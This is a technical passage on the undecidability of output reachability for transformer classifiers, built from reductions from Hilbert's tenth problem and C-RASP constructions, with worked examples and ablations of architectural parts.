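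The hard part of proving the theorem was expressing exponential growth with polynomial equations. By 1961 Davis, Putnam and Robinson had proved the result for equations that may also contain powers with an unknown exponent, such as 2ˣ. As *Hilbert's tenth problem for finitely generated rings* (2026) recounts, they had also shown that expressing exponentiation by a polynomial equation would be enough. The Fibonacci numbers grow exponentially, and Matiyasevich completed the proof in 1970 by showing that a polynomial equation can define the relation "y is the Fibonacci number with index 2x". Later accounts use Pell equations, x² − dy² = 1. For d = 2, the solutions in natural numbers begin (1, 0), (3, 2), (17, 12), (99, 70) and (577, 408), and after (3, 2), each is almost six times as large as the one before.

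Token counts cannot be negative, so the proof needs the version of Hilbert's tenth problem over the natural numbers. This version is also undecidable. Every integer is the difference of two natural numbers, so replacing each unknown x by x₁ − x₂ turns the original problem over the integers into this one. *Further results on Hilbert's Tenth Problem* (2017) states that this version stays undecidable with only nine unknowns.

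### Multiplication by averaging

To check x² − 2y² = 1, a classifier has to square two counts. Neither uniform attention nor a ReLU network can do this alone. Uniform attention only computes averages, and a ReLU network computes a function made of finitely many linear pieces, whereas the graph of x² is curved.

A ReLU network can multiply in one special case. If u lies between 0 and 1, and v is either 0 or 1, then

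$$\max(0,\ u - (1 - v)) = u \cdot v.$$

When v = 1, the left side is u. When v = 0, it is max(0, u − 1), which is 0 because u is at most 1. So v acts as a switch in the network that lets u through or blocks it.

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues combine this switch with two rounds of averaging. The embedding gives each token its own coordinate, which is 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The classifier also appends an end marker, with its own coordinate, to every message. Suppose the message has x a's and y b's, and its length including the marker is N.

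In layer 1, uniform attention averages these coordinates over all positions. Every position then holds the share of a's (x/N), the share of b's (y/N) and the share of the marker (1/N). The feedforward network receives these averages along with the earlier vector, which still records the position's token, so it can use "this token is an a" as the switch v and x/N as u. The result is x/N at each of the x positions with an a and 0 everywhere else.

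Layer 2 averages again. The sum over all positions is x · x/N, and dividing by N gives x²/N². The same steps produce y²/N² and 1/N². To get the mixed product xy/N², the network keeps the share of a's only at positions with a b.

For the message "aaabb" the length with the marker is 6, and the shares are 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The switched values and their averages are:

| Token | a | a | a | b | b | end | Average |
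|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a's, on at a's | 3/6 | 3/6 | 3/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9/36 |
| Share of b's, on at b's | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/6 | 2/6 | 0 | 4/36 |
| Share of the marker, on at the marker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/36 |

The final network only has to add and subtract. It computes 9/36 − 2 · 4/36 − 1/36 = 0, so the counts solve the equation.

### The end marker and the test for zero

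The marker supplies the 1 on the right-hand side of x² − 2y² = 1. It occurs exactly once in every input, so its share, 1/N, gives the input length N. The shares of a's and b's alone would not be enough, because six a's and four b's have the same proportions as three a's and two b's, but only the smaller pair solves the equation.

For a general equation, the proof uses the end marker to give all terms the same degree, a step called homogenising. For example, in x² − y − 3 = 0, the classifier can compute x²/N² and y/N, but it cannot simply add them because their denominators differ. The number of end markers, z, is always 1, so x² − yz − 3z² has the same value as the original polynomial. Each term now contains a product of two counts, so the classifier can compute each term, and therefore the whole polynomial, divided by N². Since N² is positive, the division does not change whether the value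 is positive, negative or zero.

The test for zero takes one more step, because the classifier accepts when its output is above 0. Let p be the value of the polynomial. It is an integer, so p = 0 holds exactly when p + 1 > 0 and 1 − p > 0. The smaller of these two numbers is 1 − |p|, and the classifier computes it divided by N². For x² − 2y² = 1, the output is

$$\frac{1}{N^2} - \left|\frac{x^2}{N^2} - \frac{2y^2}{N^2} - \frac{1}{N^2}\right|.$$

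A few messages show how it behaves:

| Message | N | x² − 2y² − 1 | Output | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 a | 2 | 0 | 1/4 | accept |
| 2 a's, 1 b | 4 | 1 | 0 | reject |
| 3 a's, 2 b's | 6 | 0 | 1/36 | accept |
| 4 a's, 2 b's | 7 | 7 | −6/49 | reject |
| 17 a's, 12 b's | 30 | 0 | 1/900 | accept |

All ten arrangements of three a's and two b's are witnesses, and the shortest witness is the single token a. The classifier could also follow the tiling proof's convention that an output of exactly 1 means "accept" by outputting 1 − |p|/N², which is 1 only if p = 0.

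Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues write the test for zero as 1 − p² > 0. This is correct for integers, but it doubles the degree of the polynomial, and each extra degree would require another layer. The two separate inequalities avoid these extra layers.

Now take x² = 2y² with x at least 1. The classifier outputs the smaller of 1/N² − |x²/N² − 2y²/N²| and the share x/N. No message makes this output positive, because the equation has no solution in positive integers. In any solution x would be even, say x = 2u, so y² = 2u² and y would be even too. Halving both numbers would give a smaller solution, and the halving could go on forever, which is impossible for positive integers.

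Running the classifier on more and more messages would never reveal this. Seven a's and five b's miss x² = 2y² by 1, since 49 − 50 = −1. Seventeen a's and twelve b's miss by 1 in the other direction, as do 99 a's and 70 b's. The equation x² − 2y² = 1 has infinitely many solutions in positive integers, and each gives a message on which the output is exactly 0, the threshold.

### Why two layers are enough

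Polynomials of higher degree need only more rounds of the same procedure. After layer 2, every position holds x²/N², which lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as u in the next round. A third average then gives x³/N³, and a polynomial of degree d takes d layers. One of the paper's examples is a condition on a news text:

7 · #nvidia · #intel · #deal + 2 · #shares − 8 · #war > 10,

where # stands for the number of occurrences of a word. Its degree is 3. A text that contains "nvidia", "intel" and "deal" once each and "shares" twice has a value of 7 + 4 − 10 = 1 above the threshold. With the marker N is 6, so a classifier with three layers outputs 1/216 and accepts.

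The undecidability theorem gets by with two layers because any Diophantine equation can be broken down into equations of degree 2. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) uses an even simpler form, credited to Matiyasevich, in which each equation is of the type x = c, x + y = z or x · y = z. The trick is to introduce a new unknown for every intermediate product. The equation x³ = y² + 2, for example, becomes the system

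- u = x²,
- ux = y² + 2.

It has the solution x = 3, y = 5, u = 9. The classifier's vocabulary gets a third token, for u, and the message now has 17 tokens instead of the 8 for the original equation. The longer message and larger vocabulary replace the third layer.

A classifier can check all equations of a system at once. Layer 1 computes the shares of all tokens, and layer 2 computes all products of two shares. The final network computes 1/N² − |pᵢ|/N² for each equation i and outputs the smallest value, which is positive only if every equation holds. One head carrying more coordinates is enough for any number of equations, because all heads would have the same attention weights under uniform attention.

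Given a Diophantine equation, an algorithm can rewrite it as a system of quadratic equations and construct a classifier that accepts some message exactly when the system has a solution in natural numbers. Setting all unknowns to zero would correspond to the empty message, which does not count as an input, so the algorithm tests this case first and, if it is a solution, constructs a classifier that accepts everything. An algorithm for output reachability would therefore decide all Diophantine equations. This is Theorem 1.4 of Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, who also show that one layer would not be enough for their average-hard classifiers.

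The number of layers and heads is the same for all equations, while the vocabulary and vector width grow with the system. We can fix the vocabulary instead. Nine unknowns are enough for undecidability, so nine tokens and the end marker are also enough, provided the classifier can have as many layers as the degree of the equation requires.

### One classifier that contains the halting problem

So far, each equation has had its own classifier. Theorem 1.3 of the same paper concerns a single classifier when the beginning of its input is given. It uses the polynomial P(m, x₁, …, x_k) from the MRDP theorem, for which P = 0 has a solution in x₁, …, x_k exactly when program number m halts on its own number. The classifier for this polynomial has a token a for m and further tokens for the other unknowns, including those that the quadratic system adds. If the input starts with m a's, the classifier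 accepts some continuation in the other tokens exactly when program number m halts on its own number.

For this one classifier, therefore, no algorithm can decide for every m whether such a continuation exists. This is consistent with the earlier observation that output reachability for a single classifier has one fixed answer, because the question about continuations has infinitely many instances, one for each m, all with the same weights. An engineer asks a question of this form when checking whether some user message can follow a given prompt and trigger a given label.

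More generally, the theorem covers every semi-decidable counting property, where a counting property is one that depends only on how often each token occurs. For every such property there is a two-layer classifier with some extra tokens, such that a message has the property exactly when adding suitable extra tokens makes the classifier accept it. The composite numbers are again an example. The classifier accepts a message of 15 a's once one u and three v's are added, because 15 = (1 + 2)(3 + 2). It never accepts a message of seven a's, however many u's and v's are added.

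### Exactly the polynomial conditions

By Theorem 1.1, the construction can express all Boolean combinations of polynomial inequalities in the token counts, meaning inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". These are the semialgebraic conditions. The classifier handles "and" by taking the smaller of two outputs and "or" by taking the larger. For "not", it replaces p with 1 − p, which works because p is an integer, so p > 0 fails exactly when 1 − p > 0.

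Theorem 1.2 proves the converse for classifiers that use average-hard attention without positions or masks. Every such classifier, even one whose attention is not uniform, accepts exactly the messages whose token counts satisfy some Boolean combination of polynomial inequalities.

The proof relies on the lack of positional information. Two positions with the same token start with the same vector, compute the same scores and receive the same averages, so their vectors remain equal in every layer. With m tokens and the end marker, a layer never has more than m + 1 different vectors, however long the message is. For the same reason, an attention head gives the highest score either to all occurrences of a token or to none, so it selects from finitely many sets of tokens. For two tokens, the marker and two layers, there are at most 2¹⁸ = 262,144 combinations of such selections. Each ReLU node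 adds further cases, since it either passes a value on or returns 0.

Fix one of these combinations. Every number in the classifier is then a ratio of two polynomials in the counts. If a head attends to all a's and all c's, for example, and their values are r and s, it returns

$$\frac{x_a r + x_c s}{x_a + x_c}.$$

A combination is correct for a message if the chosen tokens have the highest scores and the ReLU nodes behave as assumed. These requirements and the condition for acceptance are inequalities between ratios, and multiplying by the denominators turns them into polynomial inequalities. The classifier accepts the message if all these inequalities hold for at least one of the finitely many combinations.

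Such a classifier therefore cannot determine whether the number of a's is even. In a message made only of a's, the inequalities have one unknown. A polynomial in one unknown keeps the same sign once the unknown is large enough, so the classifier either accepts all sufficiently long messages of this kind or rejects them all, whereas the number of a's alternates between even and odd as the message grows. The theorem also provides a way to prove that a particular classifier has no witness, by translating it into polynomial inequalities and showing that they have no solution in natural numbers, as with x² = 2y².

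The argument does not carry over to softmax. If the scores depend on token shares, the attention weights contain exponentials of ratios of counts, and multiplying by denominators does not remove them. Even so, *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that for six tokens there are conditions on the counts that no softmax transformer can express, even with real-valued weights and positional encodings.

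### What this settles about softmax

The undecidability proof uses only uniform attention, so the classifiers in the reduction are exactly softmax classifiers, not approximations of them. Lin and Barcelo (2025), in *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers*, call this connection between uniform attention and softmax folklore. Changing the temperature has no effect, because all the scores are zero and remain zero when divided by it. For this class, the answer to the question Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open about softmax is therefore yes.

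Output reachability is also undecidable for every larger class that includes these simple classifiers, such as softmax classifiers with optional positional encodings, because an algorithm for the larger class would also work for the simple classifiers.

The proof of Theorem 1.4 also uses only rational weights, so every classifier in the reduction has a finite description. Dooley and colleagues, by contrast, construct a softmax transformer that accepts a string of bits if its share of 1s is below Chaitin's Ω, the probability that a certain universal program halts on random input. No algorithm can compute Ω, so no algorithm can determine for every string whether this transformer accepts it. The undecidability in their construction comes from a real-valued weight that no finite description could supply to a verifier.

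Theorem 1.2 shows that softmax can imitate average-hard attention in classifiers without positions or masks. The proof translates the average-hard classifier into polynomial inequalities on token counts, then builds a new classifier for them with uniform attention. The new classifier does not copy the old one's attention pattern. This method fails with positional information, because the label may then depend on the order of the tokens as well as their counts. An average-hard head can also use positional information to pick out a single position, as the heads in the tiling proof do when they look up a neighbouring tile.

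With softmax, such lookups become less accurate as the input gets longer. If the right position's score exceeds every other score by 10, each wrong position gets about 1/22,000 of the right one's weight. In an input of 22,000 tokens, the wrong positions together then get about as much weight as the right one, and in an input ten times as long, they get ten times as much. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) deals with this by multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the input length n. A score difference of 2 before this scaling then gives each wrong position 1/n² of the right one's weight, and all of them together less than 1/n.

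Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, trace the difficulty to a lemma by Michael Hahn. The lemma applies to softmax transformers with fixed weights, bounded positional encodings and feedforward steps that cannot magnify small differences without limit. In such transformers, changing one token of an input of length n changes the output by at most a constant divided by n. With average-hard attention, the change can stay the same size at every length. The counting proof is compatible with the lemma because its classifier needs only a small difference between outputs, accepting 1/N² and rejecting 0.

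Yang and colleagues get around the lemma either by using encodings that grow with the position or by lowering the temperature as the input gets longer. Lowering the temperature lets softmax approximate any average-hard transformer, but the temperature has to be somewhat lower than the gap between the best score and the next best. In the tiling proof, this gap shrinks with every row.

Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, go further and prove that softmax transformers can exactly imitate average-hard attention if the number of bits grows logarithmically with the input length. Their softmax transformers may have different weights for each input length, as long as a simple algorithm can compute them. They say it "remains unclear" whether a single softmax transformer with the same weights at all lengths can imitate average-hard attention. This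 fixed-weight case is the one that matters for transferring other theorems about output reachability from average-hard attention to softmax.

The counting proof also doesn't cover classifiers with a causal mask, which most text-generating models have. Under a mask, the share of a's differs from position to position, and the second average no longer gives the product of two counts.

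## Undecidability with a causal mask and linear counting

A causal mask makes it harder to multiply using averages, but it gives a classifier information about order, because the shares at each position now depend on which tokens come before it. Yang, Bergsträßer, Zetzsche, Chiang and Lin proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that this information is enough to make output reachability undecidable. Their proof uses C-RASP, a small formal language whose programs count earlier positions and compare the counts. C-RASP programs cannot multiply two counts, so the witness has to contain every multiplication written out as repeated addition.

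### Programs that only count and compare

*Counting Like Transformers* introduced C-RASP as a variant of RASP, an earlier programming language for describing what transformers compute. A C-RASP program is a list of rules, and each rule has a value at every position of the input. There are four kinds:

- A token test is true if the position holds a particular token, such as a.
- A Boolean rule combines other rules with "and", "or" and "not".
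- A count, #[φ], is the number of positions up to and including the current one at which φ is true. For a token a, the short form is #a.
- A comparison checks a linear combination of counts against a constant, as in 2·#a − 3·#b ≤ 5.

All coefficients are fixed integers. The program accepts the input if its last rule is true at the last position.

The majority language contains the strings with more a's than b's. Its program is the single rule #a > #b.

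A program for brackets needs one more step. Write a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, and suppose that brackets may nest at most four deep. A string is correct if no beginning of it has more b's than a's or more than four unclosed a's, and if the totals are equal at the end:

1. *inside* := 0 ≤ #a − #b ≤ 4
2. *violations* := #[not *inside*]
3. *accept* := (*violations* = 0) and (#a = #b)

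The string abba, which stands for "())(", has equal totals but closes a bracket too early:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | b | a |
| #a − #b | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| *inside* | true | true | false | true |
| *violations* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The program rejects it because *violations* is 1 at the end. The standard way to enforce a rule at every position is to count violations and require the count to be zero, and the undecidability proof uses this method repeatedly.

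The depth of a program is the largest number of counts nested inside one another. The majority program has depth 1, and the bracket program has depth 2 because it counts the positions where a comparison of counts fails.

### What C-RASP has to do with transformers

Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025) proved in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* that C-RASP programs of depth k accept exactly the same languages as a class of softmax classifiers with k layers. These classifiers have a causal mask, a start token before every message and no positional encodings, and they round to a fixed number of bits everywhere except inside the attention average.

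The majority rule shows how a layer can compute a comparison. A head with uniform attention averages the value 1 for each a, −1 for each b and −1 for the start token. This average is (#a − #b − 1) divided by the number of visible positions, which is at least 0 exactly when #a > #b. If the classifier rounds downwards, even a tiny negative average stays negative. The start token supplies the constant −1, much as the end marker supplied the constant in the proof without a mask.

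Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang also tested whether depth matters in trained models, using strings with a fixed number of alternating blocks of a's and b's (aabba has three). In theory, k layers can handle k + 2 blocks but not k + 3. One-layer transformers reached 100% accuracy on three blocks and 22% on four, and two-layer transformers reached 100% on four and 51% on five. Deep models matched the theory less closely. Ten-layer transformers reached only 62% on twelve blocks, although ten layers are enough in theory.

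C-RASP is also used to predict length generalisation, the ability to work correctly on inputs longer than those seen in training. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied an idealised learner that fits all inputs up to a given length and prefers simple transformers. They proved that if a C-RASP program exists for the task, this learner eventually finds transformers that also work on inputs twice as long as those in training.

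Huang and colleagues then trained real transformers on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. The tasks included 17 regular languages (languages that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise). They found a program for 13 of these, in some cases with extra rules about nearby or periodic positions, and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised to the longer strings for the 13 languages with programs and failed on the other four. One of the failures was the language of strings over a, b and e whose last letter other than e is b. Recognising it only requires remembering the latest a or b.

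Later work supports the connection. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for deciding whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. In their experiments, the algorithm's answers predicted length generalisation better than earlier classifications did. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) call the theory "highly predictive" in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, though it gives no figure for how long the training examples must be.

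But C-RASP probably covers only part of what transformers learn well, because they also seem to learn some conditions that it cannot express. Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained softmax encoders to accept a string if its number of b's is at most the k-th power of its number of a's, for k from 1 to 5. No C-RASP program can do this when k is 2 or more. After training on strings of up to 500 tokens, the encoders were at least 94% accurate on strings of 501 to 1,000. This is weaker evidence than a similar accuracy would be in the tests of Huang and colleagues, which required a correct prediction at every position, because guessing gives 50% on this balanced yes-or-no test. The encoders also had no mask, so they are outside the class that C-RASP describes.

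### Multiplication written out in the input

As before, the reduction starts from a Diophantine equation, splits it into equations of the types x = c, x + y = z and x · y = z, and represents the unknowns by letter counts.

The first two types are easy. For x = 5, the program requires #x = 5 and no other letters. For x + y = z, it requires #x + #y = #z and no other letters.

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues proved that a C-RASP program whose answer doesn't depend on the order of the letters can check only linear conditions on the counts, possibly combined with conditions on remainders. So no such program accepts exactly the strings with #x · #y = #z. The undecidability proof instead uses a program that accepts only strings whose letters are in a particular order, chosen so that linear comparisons guarantee that #x · #y = #z.

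Each unknown gets a second, marked letter, such as Y for y and Z for z. To show that n · m = nm, the input consists of n x's followed by m blocks, and each block contains n z's, one y, n Z's and one Y. For n = 2 and m = 3, it is

xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY

without the spaces. This string has two x's, three y's and six z's, so its counts satisfy x · y = z. The marked letters only help with checking.

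The program enforces the pattern with these rules:

1. Only the letters x, y, z, Y and Z occur.
2. At every position, #y − #Y is 0 or 1, and at the end it is 0.
3. At every x, #y = 0 and #z = 0.
4. At every z, #y = #Y.
5. At every Z, #y = #Y + 1.
6. At every y, #z − #Z = #x.
7. At every Y, and at the end, #z = #Z.

Rule 2 makes y and Y alternate, starting with y. Rule 3 puts the x's first. Rules 4 and 5 put the z's of a block before its y, and the Z's between its y and its Y. These rules fix the order of the groups but not their sizes.

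Rules 6 and 7 fix the sizes. At the start of the first block, #z − #Z is 0. It must equal #x when the y arrives, so exactly n z's come before the y. It must be 0 again at the Y, so exactly n Z's follow. The next block then starts from 0 and the argument repeats. In the example, the values at the ends of the half-blocks are:

| Letter | y | Y | y | Y | y | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 20 |
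| #z | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| #Z | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| #z − #Z | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The Z's are necessary because a C-RASP count always runs from the start of the input. By the third block #z has reached 6, which is not enough to determine how many z's the block contains. Subtracting #Z removes the earlier blocks from the count.

The string xx zyZY zzzyZZZY zzyZZY also has six z's, but its blocks have different sizes. It fails rule 6 at the first y, where #z − #Z is 1 and #x is 2.

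Rule 7 of the program printed in the paper lacks the condition at the end, so extra z's could follow the last Y and make the product too large. Adding the condition repairs the proof.

### Joining the equations

A system of equations needs one string with a segment for each equation and a separator $ between segments. In segment i, the number of separators so far, #$, is i − 1, so the program can apply the rules for equation i to that segment alone by counting only positions where #$ = i − 1.

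As an example, take the question whether 6 is the product of two consecutive numbers. It becomes the system x · y = z, x + e = y, e = 1, z = 6, and a witness is

xxzzyZZYzzyZZYzzyZZY$xxeyyy$e$zzzzzz.

The unmarked letters have these counts:

| Segment | Equation | x | y | e | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x · y = z | 2 | 3 | | 6 |
| 2 | x + e = y | 2 | 3 | 1 | |
| 3 | e = 1 | | | 1 | |
| 4 | z = 6 | | | | 6 |

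Each segment solves its own equation, but all segments must use the same values for the unknowns. The program therefore compares the counts within each column of the table, and these comparisons are also linear.

The formula printed in the paper has two mistakes, neither of which affects the theorem. First, it joins the conditions for the different unknowns with "or", but the proof needs "and" because all columns must agree. Suppose the last equation were z = 7, which makes the system unsolvable. With "or", the program would accept the same string with a seventh z at the end, because the x column still agrees. Second, the formula compares an unknown's count even in segments whose equations do not contain that unknown, where the count is always zero. It should skip those segments, whose cells are empty in the table.

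If an unknown occurs twice in one equation, as in x · x = z, the system replaces one occurrence with a copy x′, defined by x′ = x + e and e = 0, so that each factor has its own letter in every segment.

An algorithm can write out this program for any Diophantine equation, and the program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. Because Hilbert's tenth problem is undecidable, no algorithm can decide for every C-RASP program whether it accepts any string. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues prove this as Theorem 3.1 and use it to show that no computable bound exists on the length of the training examples needed for perfect length generalisation.

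### From three nested counts to two

The joined program has depth 3 because its counts are nested three levels deep. It enforces rule 6 throughout a segment by counting violations, each violation depends on counts such as #x, and those counts now include only positions where a third count, #$, has the right value. The paper describes its formulas as having depth 2, but that figure depends on a general reduction in its appendix.

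The reduction moves the innermost results into the input. Each letter gets a label with its segment number, so an x in segment 2 is a different token from an x in segment 4. The program checks at every position that the label matches the number of separators, which takes depth 2. It can then count the x's in segment 2 by their label, without counting separators again, so Rule 6 also has depth 2. The same method works for any C-RASP program, however deeply its counts are nested. It changes which strings the program accepts, but not whether it accepts any.

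Output reachability is undecidable for softmax classifiers with two layers, a causal mask and no positional encodings. This follows from the equivalence between depth and layers. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless presents a tool that answers such questions for many C-RASP programs.

### A witness for a sum of fourth powers

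The conference slides for *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* illustrate the reduction with the equation

$$x^4 + y^4 + z^4 = w^4,$$

which has the solution x = 95,800, y = 217,519, z = 414,560 and w = 422,481. (The program must also require these numbers to be positive, because otherwise 0⁴ + 0⁴ + 1⁴ = 1⁴ gives a very short witness.)

The four numbers add up to 1,150,360, so writing down the solution takes a little over a million letters. But the input also has to show every product. For w⁴, one segment shows w · w = w², with 422,481 blocks. Another shows w² · w² = w⁴, with about 178 billion blocks that have about 178 billion unmarked letters each. This makes about 3.2 × 10²² unmarked letters and as many marked ones. The segments for x⁴, y⁴ and z⁴ together need the same number again, since these powers add up to w⁴.

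A classifier without a mask can accept a much shorter witness for the same solution, because it does some or all of the multiplication itself:

| Classifier | What the witness contains | Length |
|---|---|---|
| No mask, four layers | the four numbers | about 1.15 million tokens |
| No mask, two layers | the four numbers and their squares | about 407 billion tokens |
| Causal mask, two layers | every multiplication written out | more than 10²³ tokens |

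### How the work is divided in the three proofs

Like the tiling proof, the C-RASP proof puts a written record in the input, in this case a record of multiplications. The classifier checks the record by comparing totals at each position. Because it doesn't have to look anything up, it needs neither position numbers nor attention that selects a single position, and its only information about order comes from the mask. The proof with token counts instead puts only the values of the unknowns in the input, and the classifier multiplies them itself.

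Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues call their theorem stronger than the earlier ones because C-RASP is more restricted than the classifiers in those proofs. C-RASP is more restricted in arithmetic, since it cannot multiply counts, but it can distinguish "()" from ")(", which the two-layer classifiers without a mask or positional information cannot do. Neither class contains the other, so undecidability for one does not by itself imply it for the other.

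## Which parts of the architecture are responsible

The three undecidability proofs use different parts of the transformer. We can test which parts matter by removing them one at a time. If removing a part makes output reachability decidable, then every undecidability proof for that kind of classifier depends on that part. It isn't enough for one proof to fail, because another may still work. Published theorems settle some of these cases, and short arguments from the definitions settle others.

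### Averaging

Output reachability is decidable for classifiers that have no positional encodings and use unique-hard attention instead of averaging. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) proved this in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct* for any rational weights, with or without a mask.

The main reason is that such a classifier computes only finitely many different vectors, however long its inputs are. A vocabulary of two tokens gives two starting vectors. A unique-hard head copies one existing vector, so a position's new vector depends only on its own old vector and the copied one. With one head per layer and no mask, there are at most 2 · 2 = 4 different vectors after layer 1, 4 · 4 = 16 after layer 2 and 16 · 16 = 256 after layer 3. The attention scores don't add to this number, because the head uses them only to choose which position to copy.

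More precise arithmetic does not help. If the weights and embeddings are multiples of ½, then for messages of any length, the numbers are multiples of ¼ after one attention layer and ⅛ after two. An averaging head, by contrast, divides by the number of positions it attends to. Under uniform attention, the end marker's share is 1/2 in a message with one token, 1/3 with two, 1/4 with three, and so on.

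An algorithm also has to determine which vectors can occur together in one message. For every layer and every possible vector, Bergsträßer and colleagues write a formula in linear temporal logic that is true at exactly the positions holding that vector. This logic can express statements about order, such as "some earlier position holds an a".

The toy filter shows what such a formula must express. Its score is 2 for *hello* and 1 for *prize*. If a mask hides the current position and all later ones, a unique-hard head copies the vector of *hello* if any *hello* came earlier, and the vector of *prize* if only *prize* came earlier. At the first position, the head has nothing to copy and returns zero. For later layers, the formulas describe the order of vectors instead of tokens. The final formula is true for exactly the messages the classifier accepts, and a known algorithm decides whether any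 message satisfies it.

This theorem does not extend to all positional encodings. With the encodings of the tiling proof, unique-hard attention is enough to check a tiling, as a few changes to that construction show:

- In layer 1, positions 0 to r tie for the highest score. With rightmost tie-breaking, the head selects position r and copies the row number and row start stored there. For position 7, it selects position 3 and copies 3 and 6. It no longer needs the fraction 1/(r + 1), so layer 2 can go.
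- The lookups in layer 3 already attend to a single position.
- In the last layer, the head can use the number of violations as the score. It then copies the number from a position with the most violations, which is 0 only if the whole word is valid.

So output reachability is undecidable for unique-hard attention with these encodings. The undecidability depends on a source of unlimited different numbers, such as averaging or a positional encoding that grows without limit.

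### Position information

The tiling proof needs position information. Without positional encodings or a mask, a classifier gives the example puzzle's solution, s a b a c f, the same label as s a a b c f, which has the same symbols in a different order. It also has no addresses for looking up neighbouring cells.

The counting proof needs neither position encodings nor a mask, because any ordering of the right numbers of tokens is a witness. Output reachability therefore remains undecidable without position information, although the proof that relies on that information no longer works. The C-RASP proof falls between these two because its mask provides information about token order but not exact positions.

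A mask can sometimes even replace position numbers. Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal showed this in *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling* (2020) for encoder-decoder transformers, in which an encoder processes the input and a decoder then generates outputs one at a time. At step t, their decoder has to fetch the t-th input token without position numbers. The mask hides later tokens, so the decoder can track each token's share of the input up to that point. In the input "# a b", where # marks the start, the shares of a and b are 1/2 and 0 after the a, and 1/3 and 1/3 after the b. Only the newest token's share has risen, so the decoder can identify that token as b. It then attends to all visible b's. Their vectors are identical, so their average is the vector it needs.

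Bhattamishra and colleagues used this method to prove that encoder-decoder transformers with a mask and no positional encodings are Turing-complete, meaning they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. The proof uses average-hard attention and unlimited precision.

### The residual connection

In the counting proof, the residual connection passes the identity of the current token to the feedforward network. Without it, the network receives only the attention averages. Under uniform attention without a mask, these averages are the same at every position, so all positions have identical vectors after one layer.

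For the message "aaabb" with its end marker, every position then holds the shares 3/6, 2/6 and 1/6. The network can no longer set the share of a's to zero at positions that don't hold an a, so layer 2 averages six copies of 3/6 and gets 3/6. The original classifier gets 9/36, which is the required square.

More layers don't help, because averaging identical vectors has no effect. All layers after the first attention step therefore act like one long ReLU network whose inputs are the token shares. The network's output is a piecewise linear function of those shares, which makes output reachability decidable if the classifier also has no positional encodings. As in the translation of average-hard classifiers into polynomial inequalities, there are finitely many cases, depending on which ReLU nodes return 0. But here the conditions in each case are linear in the shares, so multiplying by N turns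 them into linear inequalities in the token counts. An algorithm can check each case for a whole-number solution.

For instance, let x and y be the numbers of a's and b's in the message, and suppose the output is max(0, x/N − 2y/N) − 1/N. This is positive exactly when x − 2y > 1, and the message "aa" is a witness.

This argument follows from the definitions and applies only to uniform attention without a mask. With a causal mask, positions differ even without a residual connection. In "aab", for example, the share of a's up to each position is 1, 1 and 2/3.

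With average-hard attention, the proof does not need the residual connection, because a second head can recover the current token. This head assigns a score of 1 to every position with the same token as the current one and 0 to all others, so it averages identical vectors and returns the current position's own vector. The network again has both the token and the shares, so the counting proof still works. Output reachability is therefore undecidable for average-hard classifiers without residual connections, positional encodings or masks. Softmax gives the other tokens some weight, which makes the copy inexact, so this argument does not cover softmax.

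In the tiling proof, an attention head can also replace the residual connection. After layer 1, a position still needs its own number and tile as well as the fraction 1/(r + 1). A head like those that Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange use to find neighbouring tiles can look up the position's own number and copy the vector that the residual connection would have carried. Layers 1 to 3 each need one extra head like this, but layer 4 needs none because it uses only the average of the violations.

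### Earlier work on residual connections

The question of whether residual connections are essential predates the work on output reachability. Pérez and colleagues used them in their 2019 proof that encoder-decoder transformers are Turing-complete, and planned to study whether the proof could work without them. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that only one of the residual connections around attention steps is essential.

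The essential residual connection is in the decoder, around the step that attends to the encoder's vectors. If the input has n vectors, average-hard attention averages over some non-empty subset of them, so this step has at most 2ⁿ − 1 possible results. Without the residual connection, the rest of the decoder layer receives only this average, so the decoder's earlier outputs can affect the rest of the layer only by changing which subset is averaged.

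Suppose the decoder receives a number Δ between 0 and 1 and has to output 0, Δ, 2Δ and so on, up to 1. If Δ is the only input vector, there is only one possible average, so the decoder produces the same output at every step. Adding a fixed number of extra input symbols doesn't help, because n input vectors have at most 2ⁿ − 1 possible averages, and a small enough Δ requires more different outputs than that.

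The other residual connections around attention are not needed because a head can use positional encodings to copy a position's own vector, much as in the tiling construction.

Bhattamishra and colleagues also trained small models with and without these connections. In a counting task, the model received a number between 0 and 100 and had to produce the next five. In a copying task, it had to repeat a sentence. They also trained models to translate from German to English. The scores are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with the correct output on a scale from 0 to 100:

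| Model | Counting | Copying | German to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0 | 100.0 | 32.9 |
| Without the essential residual connection | 0.0 | 99.7 | 24.1 |
| Without the decoder's other attention residual | 99.8 | 99.7 | 30.6 |

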